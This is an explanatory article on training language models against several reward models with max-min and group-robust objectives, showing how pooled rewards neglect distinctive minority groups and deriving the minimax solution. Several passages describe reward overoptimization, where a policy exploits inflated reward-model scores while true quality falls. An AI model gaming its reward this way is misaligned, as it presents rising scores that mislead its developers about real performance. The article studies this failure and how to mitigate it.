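# Max-min and group-robust objectives across multiple reward models for language models

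## How preference training turns many people's judgments into one reward

In preference training, developers of language-model assistants ask people which of two responses they prefer, then adjust the model toward the chosen responses. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People often disagree about which response is better, but the usual procedure combines their choices into a single reward, one number per response, and trains the model to maximize it. A model trained this way can suit some people well and others badly. Max-min and group-robust methods keep several rewards, for example one per group of people, and train the model to raise whichever is lowest.

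RLHF became famous with the release of ChatGPT and is now one of several training stages. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) places it between supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to follow instructions, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Disagreement between people matters most in the RLHF stage, because there is no correct answer to check against when they judge, for example, which of two condolence letters is better.

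### The three steps

OpenAI's InstructGPT models, described by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, are still the standard example of preference training. The team began with supervised fine-tuning, training GPT-3 to imitate good responses written by hired labelers, using about 13,000 prompts. The result is the reference policy, π_ref. A "policy" here is the language model seen as a probability distribution, where π(y|x) is the probability that it gives response y to prompt x.

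In the second step labelers ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and the team split each ranking into pairwise choices. To these choices they fitted a reward model, a copy of the fine-tuned model with its last layer replaced so that it outputs a single score r(x, y). The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which makes the chance of preferring one response a logistic function of the difference in reward:

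$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal rewards mean a coin flip, a gap of 1 means a 73% chance of choosing the better response, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Fitting the reward model means making the observed choices as likely as possible, which is the same as minimizing

$$L_R(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

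where y_w is the response the labeler chose and y_l the one the labeler rejected.

This loss merges many people's judgments into one because it averages over comparisons and has no term for who made them. Suppose 100 labelers compare responses A and B, and 80 choose A. The best-fitting reward gap is ln 4, about 1.39, the gap at which Bradley-Terry predicts 80%. The gap is the same whether 80 people firmly prefer A and 20 firmly prefer B, or all 100 are undecided and each would pick A four times in five.

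InstructGPT's preference labels came from about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, who agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Because of cost, most comparisons were labeled by only one person, so the data contain little direct evidence of where labelers disagreed. To test whether the reward carried over to new people, Ouyang and colleagues divided the labelers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 72.4% on labelers from the training groups and 69.6% on those held out. This suggests that the reward generalizes within the pool, but the team had chosen the labelers partly for their agreement with the researchers, so the test is weak evidence about people at large. Ouyang and colleagues warn that the average labeler may be the wrong target, and suggest that when text mostly affects a minority group, labelers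 from that group might deserve more weight.

The third step is reinforcement learning. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the policy toward high scores, minus a charge for drifting from the reference policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)$$

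The KL penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the policy and the reference policy, multiplied by a weight β. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as the policy favors responses that the reference policy would rarely give. (This formula and those below omit the average of the divergence over prompts.) The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates people's judgments and is fitted to a limited range of text. If the policy is optimized too hard against the reward model, its score keeps rising while the real quality of the responses starts to fall. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) studies this failure, known as overoptimization.

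The penalized problem has an exact solution. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write it as

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The best policy multiplies the reference policy's probability for each response by the exponential of that response's reward over β, and Z(x) rescales the results to add up to one. In the 80-to-20 example, suppose the reference policy gives A and B equal probability. With β = 1, the trained policy favors A by four to one, the same odds as among the labelers. Weakening the penalty raises the odds to sixteen to one at β = 0.5 and to more than a million to one at β = 0.1, where the model almost never chooses B even though 20% of the labelers preferred it.

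Computing Z(x) requires summing over every possible response, so trainers approach the optimum by trial and error. InstructGPT was trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which samples responses, scores them and changes the policy in small steps.

### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets rid of both the separate reward model and the trial and error. Rafailov and colleagues turned the solution above around, so that it gives the reward in terms of the policy: r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the awkward Z(x) term cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

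$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right]$$

Training then looks like ordinary supervised learning on a fixed set of pairs. It raises the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones, most strongly for pairs the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out, the KL penalty is still present, implicit in the use of the reference model. The expectation also still pools everyone's comparisons, and β log(π/π_ref) acts as a single reward for all of them.

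### What several reward models can stand for

Papers that use more than one reward model may mean quite different things by it.

Sometimes each model stands for a group, a set of annotators or users whom the method treats as sharing one reward function. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, work this way. In their small experiment with GPT-2 and film reviews, 80% of the preference data came from a simulated group that liked positive sentiment and 20% from one that liked short responses. Neither reward model is mistaken. They describe different people, and the question is how to treat those people when one policy has to serve them all. (The same paper proves that a single pooled reward must fail a sufficiently distinctive minority to some degree.)

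In other work, each reward model represents an objective, a quality that a response should have. *Meta-Aligner* (2026) lists helpfulness, harmlessness and humor as examples. These can conflict even for one person who wants them all, as when somebody asks for help with something dangerous. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that helpfulness and harmlessness have no natural exchange rate. A developer with a single reward model still has to set one, though it may be implicit in the labeling instructions. For InstructGPT, labelers prioritized helpfulness to the user when they produced training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations.

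The same preference can be treated as a group or as an objective. The GPT-2 experiment treats liking short responses as a group's preference, but it could equally treat brevity as an objective. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses the same formula whether its groups are nationalities or topics such as mathematics and physics. The justification differs, however, because fairness is a reason to protect a badly served group of people but not obviously a reason to protect brevity.

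The remaining case is an ensemble of several noisy estimates of one reward. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on identical data, changing only the random seed, so where the five disagree, at least some are wrong. The policy can exploit an estimate that is too high, and taking the mean doesn't fully prevent this, because one badly inflated score raises the mean. Coste and colleagues therefore also tested using the lowest of the five scores for each response. When they flipped a quarter of the training labels and had the policy choose the best-scoring of many sampled responses, the mean still led to overoptimization but the minimum did not. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies this idea to DPO by treating the implicit rewards of several trained policies as independent estimates of the true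 reward and keeping the lowest.

Work on ensembles and work on groups both use the term "worst case", but they usually take the minimum at different steps. An ensemble method takes the lowest reward for each response and then averages over responses. A max-min method for groups averages each group's reward over the policy's responses and then takes the lowest average. Suppose response A has a reward of 1 for group one and 0 for group two, response B has the reverse, and response C has 0.4 for both. If we ignore the KL penalty, a policy that gives A half the time and B half the time earns each group 0.5 on average, and no policy can give the worse-off group a higher average. The ensemble method scores both A and B at 0, so it always picks C, and each group gets 0.4. This caution makes sense for noisy estimates, because a response that one estimate rates at 0 is suspect. For groups, it rules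 out a fair compromise without any benefit in return.

### The weighted sum and the max-min objective

Given K reward models r_1, …, r_K, whether for groups or for objectives, a trainer still needs one target for the policy. The common choice is a weighted sum, with weights w_k that are fixed in advance, are never negative and add up to one:

$$\textbf{Weighted sum:}\quad \max_{\pi}\; \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r_k(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

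$$\textbf{Max-min:}\quad \max_{\pi}\; \min_{k}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r_k(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

A weighted sum allows trades. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, a gain of 0.1 for group one makes up for a loss of 0.4 for group two. *MINT* (2026), which selects training pairs by their lowest-scoring objective, describes this as a recurring difficulty in work on multiple objectives: one can improve at another's expense. Under max-min no such purchase is possible, because a gain for anyone above the minimum adds nothing. Here are two made-up policies, again without the KL penalty:

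| | Reward, group one | Reward, group two | Sum with weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Sum with equal weights | Lowest reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy P | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.3 |
| Policy Q | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.5 |

Both weighted sums favor P, even the one that treats the groups equally, so the difference between the rules is more than a matter of giving small groups a fair weight. Max-min favors Q. It also accepts a loss of 0.3 for group one in return for a gain of 0.2 for group two, and it would accept the same bargain if group one made up 98% of the users. Group sizes don't appear in the formula at all. (One can also read max-min as a weighted sum whose weights an adversary picks against the policy, which is how most algorithms solve it.)

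Max-min also requires reward scores to be comparable across groups. Choices between pairs reveal only differences in reward, so adding a constant to every score from one reward model doesn't change how well it fits its data. The constant doesn't affect which policy is best under a weighted sum, because it shifts every policy's total by the same amount, but under max-min it can change which group has the lowest score and therefore which policy is best.

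Max-min protects the worst-off group, which is the one with the lowest value on the chosen measure under the current policy. This group need not be a minority, meaning one that supplies a small share of the preference data, because max-min depends on reward and not on group size. Ramesh and colleagues trained a small open model, Gemma-2B, on survey answers from five countries: Nigeria (572 items), Egypt (570), India (376), China (309) and Japan (712). After supervised fine-tuning but before preference training, the model was least accurate at telling chosen from rejected answers for groups 2 and 5. If the numbers follow the paper's order of countries, those are Egypt and Japan. Japan had the most data of the five, and China, which had the least, was not one of the two.

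## Why a single reward model neglects minority groups

A reward model fitted to pooled choices learns the average of the groups' choice probabilities, weighted by how much data each group supplied. Suppose a majority supplies 80% of the comparisons and picks response A over response B 90% of the time, while a minority supplies the other 20% and picks A 10% of the time. In the pooled data, A wins 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of comparisons. The best-fitting reward predicts this pooled rate, which is 16 percentage points below the majority's rate and 64 points above the minority's.

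Chakraborty and colleagues prove that the pooled loss is lowest when the model's predictions equal the mixture Σ η(u) p_u, where η(u) is group u's share of the data and p_u denotes the group's choice probabilities.

This assumes that one reward can represent the mixture, which is always true for two responses but can fail for three. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) that a mixture of Bradley-Terry models need not itself be a Bradley-Terry model. For example, suppose half the annotators assign three responses rewards of 4, 2 and 0, while the other half are indifferent. The top response then beats the middle one in 69% of comparisons, and the middle one beats the bottom one equally often. A single reward that fits those two rates predicts that the top response beats the bottom one 83% of the time, but it actually does so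 74% of the time. No single reward fits all three rates, so the fitted reward depends on which pairs are common in the data.

### The impossibility theorem

Chakraborty and colleagues measure how much two groups differ by the total variation distance between their choice probabilities:

$$\text{Diversity}(i,j) = \mathrm{TV}(p_i, p_j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{z}\big|p_i(z) - p_j(z)\big|$$

where z runs over the possible outcomes of a comparison. For a single pair this is just the difference in how often the groups choose A, or 0.8 in the example above.

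Their Lemma 1 turns a difference in choices into a difference in rewards. It assumes that the reward is linear, r(x, y) = ⟨φ, ψ(x, y)⟩, where φ is a list of learned weights and ψ a list of features whose length never exceeds D. If φ* fits the pooled data and φ_u* fits group u alone, then

$$\|\phi^* - \phi_u^*\| \;\ge\; \frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta(u))}{4D}, \qquad \epsilon = \text{Diversity}(u,j) - \max_{k\neq u}\text{Diversity}(k,j) > 0$$

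Here j is another group, used for comparison. The proof first shows that the pooled choice probabilities differ from group u's by at least ε(1 − η(u)). Because the features are bounded, a small change in φ changes the choice probabilities only slightly, so a sizeable gap in those probabilities implies a gap in weights.

With two groups, ε is the distance between them, and the pooled probabilities lie exactly (1 − η(u)) times that distance from group u. This gives 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for the majority and 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 for the minority. With more groups, ε is positive only if group u is farther from j than every other group is. If three groups choose A 90%, 50% and 10% of the time, the lemma guarantees nothing about the middle one, because it is a result about outliers. In the proof, Chakraborty and colleagues call the most distinctive group the "minority", whatever its share of the data.

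Theorem 1 extends the result from rewards to policies. Let F_u(π) be the usual training objective, expected reward minus the KL penalty, computed with group u's own reward. The alignment gap is how far the pooled policy falls short of the policy trained for group u alone, F_u(π_u*) − F_u(π_RLHF). The steps of the proof lead to

$$\text{Align-Gap}(u) \;\ge\; \frac{\lambda_\psi}{64\,\beta^2 L_\pi D^2}\;\epsilon^2\,(1-\eta(u))^2$$

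The published theorem has ε(1 − η(u)) without the squares. Since that product is less than one, the published bound is stronger than the proof supports.

Two terms describe the group: its distinctiveness, ε, and the share of the data that comes from everyone else, 1 − η(u). The share matters less than one might expect, because shrinking a group from 20% of the data to 1% raises (1 − η(u))² only from 0.64 to 0.98.

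The other terms make the bound less informative about a real model. λ_ψ, the smallest eigenvalue of the feature matrix, is zero if any feature is redundant, which makes the bound zero too. The proof also assumes that every response has probability at least c, and sets L_π = 1/c. A language model can produce so many different responses that c must be tiny, and the guaranteed gap shrinks with it. The factor 1/β² is also doubtful, because the proof treats the KL penalty as if its weight were 1.

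The gap also has an exact form that needs none of these constants. Substituting the closed-form best policy for group u into F_u gives

$$\text{Align-Gap}(u) = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{RLHF}}\,\|\,\pi_u^*\big)$$

In the example, if β = 1 and the reference policy gives A and B equally often, the majority's ideal policy gives A 90% of the time, the minority's gives it 10%, and the pooled policy gives it 74%. The gap is 0.10 for the majority and 1.16 for the minority. Under the untrained reference policy, each group's gap would be 0.51, so preference training leaves the minority worse off than no training.

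"Impossibility" therefore means only that a policy trained on one pooled reward can't match what a distinctive group would get from a policy of its own. But when two groups have different ideal policies, no single policy can match both, including a max-min policy, so the theorem is no reason to think that max-min training would close the gap. The theorem does show that under pooling the gap falls mostly on distinctive groups that supply little data, and a different objective could distribute it differently.

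### Accuracy as a group's share shrinks

Chakraborty and colleagues also measured the effect on reward models, using the open language model Tulu2-7B. GPT-4 simulated two groups of annotators, one choosing responses that an elementary school student could easily understand and the other choosing responses that only a PhD student in the field could understand. The team then varied the ratio of users from the two groups in the training data. The last column below, calculated from their results, averages the two groups' accuracies, weighted by each group's share of the training users.

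| Majority to minority | Accuracy, majority | Accuracy, minority | Plain average | Average weighted by share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 | 0.686 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.608 | 0.648 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.588 | 0.685 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 | 0.568 | 0.689 |

Most of the drop in accuracy for the minority has already happened at 2:1, where it is slightly below the 0.5 expected by chance. At 10:1, the reward model more often than not gives the higher score to the response the minority rejected. A developer whose test data had the same mix as the training data would miss this, because weighted accuracy barely changes, from 0.686 at 1:1 to 0.689 at 10:1. The experiment is an extreme case, though, because the two groups had opposite instructions. Each group also had only ten simulated users in the test data.

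The GPT-2 experiment with film reviews is in one way more telling, because its two groups were hardly in conflict. The 80% who liked positive sentiment were indifferent to length, and the 20% who liked short responses were indifferent to sentiment. One policy could have pleased both. Yet after ordinary RLHF with a single reward, the model wrote very positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted. (Max-min training on the same data produced reviews that were both positive and short.)

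The mixture result suggests why. If two reviews differ only in length, the majority splits evenly and the minority always picks the shorter one, so the shorter one wins 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 60% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.41. If they differ only in sentiment, the positive one wins 90% of the time, a gap of 2.2. The pooled reward still reflects the minority's preference, but only about a fifth as strongly as the majority's, so the policy can increase its reward more by making reviews positive than by making them short.

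### Counting wins instead of measuring reward

Shirali and colleagues prove that, given enough data, the reward fitted by DPO ranks responses by their Borda count, a score from voting theory. A response's Borda count is the chance that a randomly chosen annotator prefers it to an alternative drawn at random from the responses in the dataset. DPO produces this ranking because minimizing its loss makes each response's predicted average win rate equal its actual one, and the predicted rate rises with the fitted reward. The same argument applies to the reward model in RLHF.

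A win rate poorly reflects how strongly annotators feel. In one of Shirali and colleagues' examples, 90% of annotators give a response y₁ a reward of 0.5 and a response y₂ a reward of 1. The other 10% also give y₁ 0.5, but find y₂ offensive and give it −10. Average reward favors y₁, by 0.5 to −0.1, and so does max-min. But y₂ wins 56% of comparisons, because the majority, who mildly prefer it, make 90% of the comparisons, and the minority can at most reject it every time. If the minority gave y₂ −3 instead of −10, y₂ would still win 56% of comparisons, but its average reward would rise to 0.6, making it the better response on average.

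These two situations produce nearly the same choices, and collecting more of them doesn't solve the problem. Shirali and colleagues prove that no algorithm can reliably recover the ranking by average reward from anonymous comparisons. Some information about the annotators is necessary, even if only which choices came from the same person.

But Borda count doesn't always work against the worst-off. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, three equally common types of reader judge short, medium and long summaries. One type gives them rewards of 0, 1 and 4, another gives 4, 1 and 0, and the last gives 0, 1 and 0. DPO chooses the medium summary, which they call "mediocrity promotion" because the short and long summaries both have a higher average reward. Max-min would also choose the medium summary, because it is the only one that gives every type a reward of at least 1.

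The Borda count also depends on which alternatives happen to be in the dataset, which is harder to defend. Shirali and colleagues tested 1,519 questions using rewards estimated from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often each answer appeared as an alternative could change the Borda ranking for 306 of the questions and the top answer for 136. A group can therefore lose out because of how a developer sampled responses, even if nobody's preferences change.

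### How much average benefit is lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how bad the result can be for people on average. They give each person a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and assume that people choose by a Bradley-Terry rule with steepness b, so the chance of preferring x to y is σ(b(u(x) − u(y))). (They write β for b, which would clash with the strength of the KL penalty.) A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, in the worst case over populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect. If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

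$$\frac{b}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-b}}{1-e^{-b}}$$

or about 2.5 when b = 5.

The proof uses a minority with strong preferences. Let b = 5, and suppose that 20% of people give one special response a utility of 1 and all others 0. The remaining 80% give the special response 0 and all others 0.1. Every response then wins almost exactly half its comparisons, so no method can identify the special response from these comparisons, even though its average utility is 0.20 and that of the others is 0.08.

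Nash learning from human feedback, which searches for a policy that no other policy beats in more than half of comparisons, achieves this bound. With no limit on the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy, RLHF and DPO have higher distortion than the bound, but at most its square, which is about 6.4 for b = 5. When the divergence is limited, their distortion can grow exponentially with b.

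A single reward can misrepresent the majority as well as a minority, and the majority loses in the construction behind the exponential result. Nearly everyone likes response C best, but the reference policy almost never gives it, so the choice is effectively between A, which the majority likes slightly, and B, which only a tiny minority likes. Most of the comparisons are against C, and the minority's preferences make B beat C slightly more often than A does, so B gets the higher reward.

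Distortion concerns the population average, which can be good even when one group is badly served. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, therefore compare what each group receives with the best fixed policy for that group. They used people's ratings of four coffees and trained on one simulated comparison per person. Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28 for the worst-served group, meaning that the group's best policy would have given it 28% more utility. A policy that could treat groups differently reduced this to 1.08, so the loss from serving everyone alike was modest in the coffee data.

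### How far real preferences differ

The size of the problem depends on how much real groups differ. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people, using representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For a set of everyday prompts, participants chose between responses written to reflect different values, such as religious or secular advice to someone grieving. Preferences varied widely within every country. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their answers leaned toward secular values and self-expression, a range that covered only 41% of participants.

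This narrowness affects preference data before anyone fits a reward model. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four responses from a model in the usual way, the set included one with traditional values only 15% of the time. When no such response is included, people who would have chosen it can't express that preference, and no method of weighting groups can recover it afterward. Asking the model for four responses with diverse values raised the figure to 60%.

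People also differ when they describe what they want in their own words. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analyzed answers from the 1,500 participants in PRISM, a dataset in which people from 75 countries rated chatbot responses. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, but some people used it to mean sourced claims, while others meant expert opinion or unpopular views. Most other values were each requested by fewer than a quarter of participants.

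Differences between demographic groups are harder to establish. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compare 28 models. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those 55 and over. But many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a shift of one or two places may mean little.

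Other studies found little difference between groups. In *Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses* (2025), people preferred the study's risk-mitigated responses 66.8% of the time, and this overall preference did not differ significantly by location, language or experience. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which covers marketing tasks, found modest differences between countries, and its model rankings did not change significantly by age or gender. Demographic labels seem to matter for some tasks and not others, and much of the variation is between people who share a label.

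Where groups do differ, a general reward model can fit some of them much worse than others. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) tested an open reward model from OpenAssistant on the choices of PRISM participants in seven countries. Its accuracy ranged from 51.6% for Mexico, barely better than chance, to 64.1% for South Africa. Further training on Mexican participants' choices raised accuracy for Mexico to 60.9%, so those choices followed patterns that the general model had missed and were not just noisy. The same treatment lowered accuracy for South Africa by about two points. The study left out the United States and Britain, whose views it treated as the majority's, so the results don't show how much better the model fits the people it presumably suits best.

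Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven open reward models with the survey answers of 60 groups of Americans. The models differed in how closely they matched people overall but tended to favor the same groups (average rank correlation 0.67). Southerners, people with less formal education and people with incomes under $30,000 were among the best-matched groups, so a developer can't infer from a group's social position or size whether a reward model neglects it.

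Those seven models are old, but better ones don't reliably remove such biases. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) tested 27 reward models and preference-trained policies for stereotypes, not for whose preferences they match. Among the 24 with published scores on a standard benchmark, those with higher scores tended to be better at avoiding stereotypes about race and religion, but not about gender. In the five leading models examined closely, overall bias scores were near zero because opposite biases canceled out.

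## The max-min problem as a contest between policy and weights

The max-min objective is harder to optimize than a weighted sum with weights fixed before training, because the group with the lowest reward can change whenever the policy changes. The usual way to solve it is to treat it as a contest in which one player picks the policy and an adversary picks weights on the groups to make the policy's weighted reward as low as possible. The optimal policy is one that ordinary RLHF could have produced from a weighted sum if the developer had known the right weights.

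*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) derives this for one prompt at a time and uses the result to steer a model while it writes. *MPO* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2025) derives it for an average over all prompts, which is how Chakraborty and colleagues pose the problem. The steps below also use this average.

### Deriving the solution

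Let J_k(π) be the reward that group k can expect under policy π, averaged over prompts and over the policy's responses. Let w = (w_1, …, w_K) be a list of weights like those in a weighted sum. The set of all such lists is the simplex, Δ. The minimum over groups is then also a minimum over weights:

$$\min_k J_k(\pi) \;=\; \min_{w\in\Delta}\; \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, J_k(\pi)$$

This holds because a weighted average can't fall below its smallest entry, and it equals that entry when all the weight is there. If two groups expect 0.9 and 0.3, the adversary puts everything on the second group and gets 0.3. The KL penalty doesn't involve w, so the max-min problem becomes

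$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{w\in\Delta}\;\Big\{\sum_{k} w_k\, J_k(\pi) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big\}$$

In this form the policy comes first and the adversary responds to it. The reverse order would be more convenient, because choosing the best policy for fixed weights is a solved problem. The order generally matters, since whoever moves second has an advantage. But Sion's minimax theorem (1958) guarantees that both orders give the same value if the expression is linear in one player's choice and concave in the other's, and some technical conditions hold.

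Both properties hold here. For a fixed policy, the expression is a sum of weights times constants, so it is linear in w. For fixed weights, the expected reward is linear in the policy's probabilities. The KL divergence is strictly convex in them, so subtracting it leaves something strictly concave. We can therefore swap the maximum and the minimum:

$$\min_{w\in\Delta}\;\max_{\pi}\;\Big\{\sum_{k} w_k\, J_k(\pi) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big\}$$

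(The theorem treats the policy as a free choice of probabilities. The expression is not concave in the parameters of a neural network, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that actual training will reach the solution.)

The inner problem is now ordinary RLHF with the single reward r_w(x, y) = Σ w_k r_k(x, y), and its solution has the exponential form given earlier:

$$\pi_w(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z_w(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_w(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z_w(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_w(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

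To find the value that this policy achieves, rearrange the first equation as DPO does, into r_w = β log(π_w/π_ref) + β log Z_w. Substituting this into the inner problem shows that any policy π achieves

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\beta \log Z_w(x)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_w)$$

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is zero when π = π_w. The policy has now dropped out, and what remains is a problem in the weights alone:

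$$w^* = \arg\min_{w\in\Delta}\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\beta \log \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\sum_k w_k\, r_k(x,y)\Big)\Big]$$

The expression in brackets is a log-partition function, the logarithm of a sum of exponentials of linear functions of w. Such functions are convex, so any local minimum is global. The search is over K weights, whereas the original problem optimized a probability for every possible response to every prompt. The solution w* is the vector of worst-case weights, and π_{w*} is the max-min policy.

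So the max-min policy is also a weighted-sum policy. This is consistent with the earlier comparison of policy P, with rewards of 0.9 and 0.3, and policy Q, with rewards of 0.6 and 0.5. Max-min favored Q, while two weighted sums favored P because they gave group one too much weight. Any sum that gives group one a weight below 0.4 favors Q.

Because the weights add up to one, the best policy for given weights also has a second form, which Wang and colleagues use:

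$$\pi_w(y|x) \;\propto\; \prod_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k(y|x)^{w_k}$$

where π_k is the policy trained for group k alone, with the same β and reference policy. A developer who already has one policy per group can find the weights and mix the policies' probabilities without further reinforcement learning.

Finding the weights still requires approximation, because nobody can sum over every possible response. Wang and colleagues sample prompts, draw several responses to each from the reference policy, and then adjust the weights in small steps. The logarithm of a sample average is a biased estimate of the logarithm of the true average, so their error bound has one part that shrinks with more steps and another that shrinks only with more responses per prompt.

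Swapping the order in this way also works when a developer wants the most helpful policy that meets a minimum standard of safety. The adversary then chooses a single multiplier, zero or greater, on the safety requirement. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, find the multiplier before training the policy, because methods that keep updating both take a lot of computation and are often unstable. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) also reduces its problem to one multiplier. Unlike max-min, these methods require the developer to say how much safety is enough.

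### An example with three responses

Suppose there is one prompt with three responses, and the reference policy gives each a probability of one third. Response A has a reward of 1 for group one and 0 for group two, B has the reverse, and C has a reward of 0.6 for both. Let β = 0.1, and suppose that group one makes up 80% of the population. The table shows the best policy for several choices of weights.

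| Weights, groups one and two | Probability of A, B, C | Reward, group one | Reward, group two | Population average | β log Z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8, 0.2 | 0.879, 0.002, 0.119 | 0.950 | 0.074 | 0.775 | 0.703 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.468, 0.063, 0.468 | 0.749 | 0.344 | 0.668 | 0.566 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.212, 0.212, 0.576 | 0.558 | 0.558 | 0.558 | 0.545 |
| 0.2, 0.8 | 0.002, 0.879, 0.119 | 0.074 | 0.950 | 0.249 | 0.703 |

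With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the weighted rewards of A, B and C are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.6. Dividing by β increases the gap between A and C from 0.2 to 2, so the policy picks A about e² ≈ 7.4 times as often as C. Group two has a fifth of the weight but receives less than a tenth of group one's reward.

The adversary minimizes the value in the last column. From 0.8 and 0.2, it can lower that value by moving weight toward group two until the weights are equal. The weighted rewards for A, B and C are then 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, and the policy picks C about 2.7 times as often as A or B. Each group receives 0.558.

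For the population as a whole this is a substantial loss, from 0.775 to 0.558. Group two gains 0.484, but group one loses 0.393 and has four times as many people.

A policy that always chose C would give both groups 0.6, which is better than the max-min policy's 0.558. It isn't the max-min optimum because of the KL penalty. Always choosing C has a divergence of ln 3, about 1.10, so at β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.11 and the penalized reward is 0.49. The max-min policy has a divergence of only 0.12, so its penalty is 0.012 and its penalized reward is 0.545. As β approaches zero, the max-min policy approaches always choosing C.

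Each group would get 0.533 under the reference policy, and max-min training barely improves on that in this example. Its main effect is to keep group two from falling to 0.074, as it would under the population's weights.

### Why groups with positive weight end up equal

In the example, the adversary stopped when the two groups had equal rewards. This is a general property of the solution. If w_k increases slightly, the log-partition function rises at a rate of J_k(π_w), the reward that group k gets from the best policy for the current weights. If two groups with positive weight had different rewards, the adversary could lower this function by moving a little weight from the better-off group to the worse-off one. At the solution, therefore, every group with positive weight has the same reward. A group with zero weight must have at least that much reward, or the adversary would give it some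 weight.

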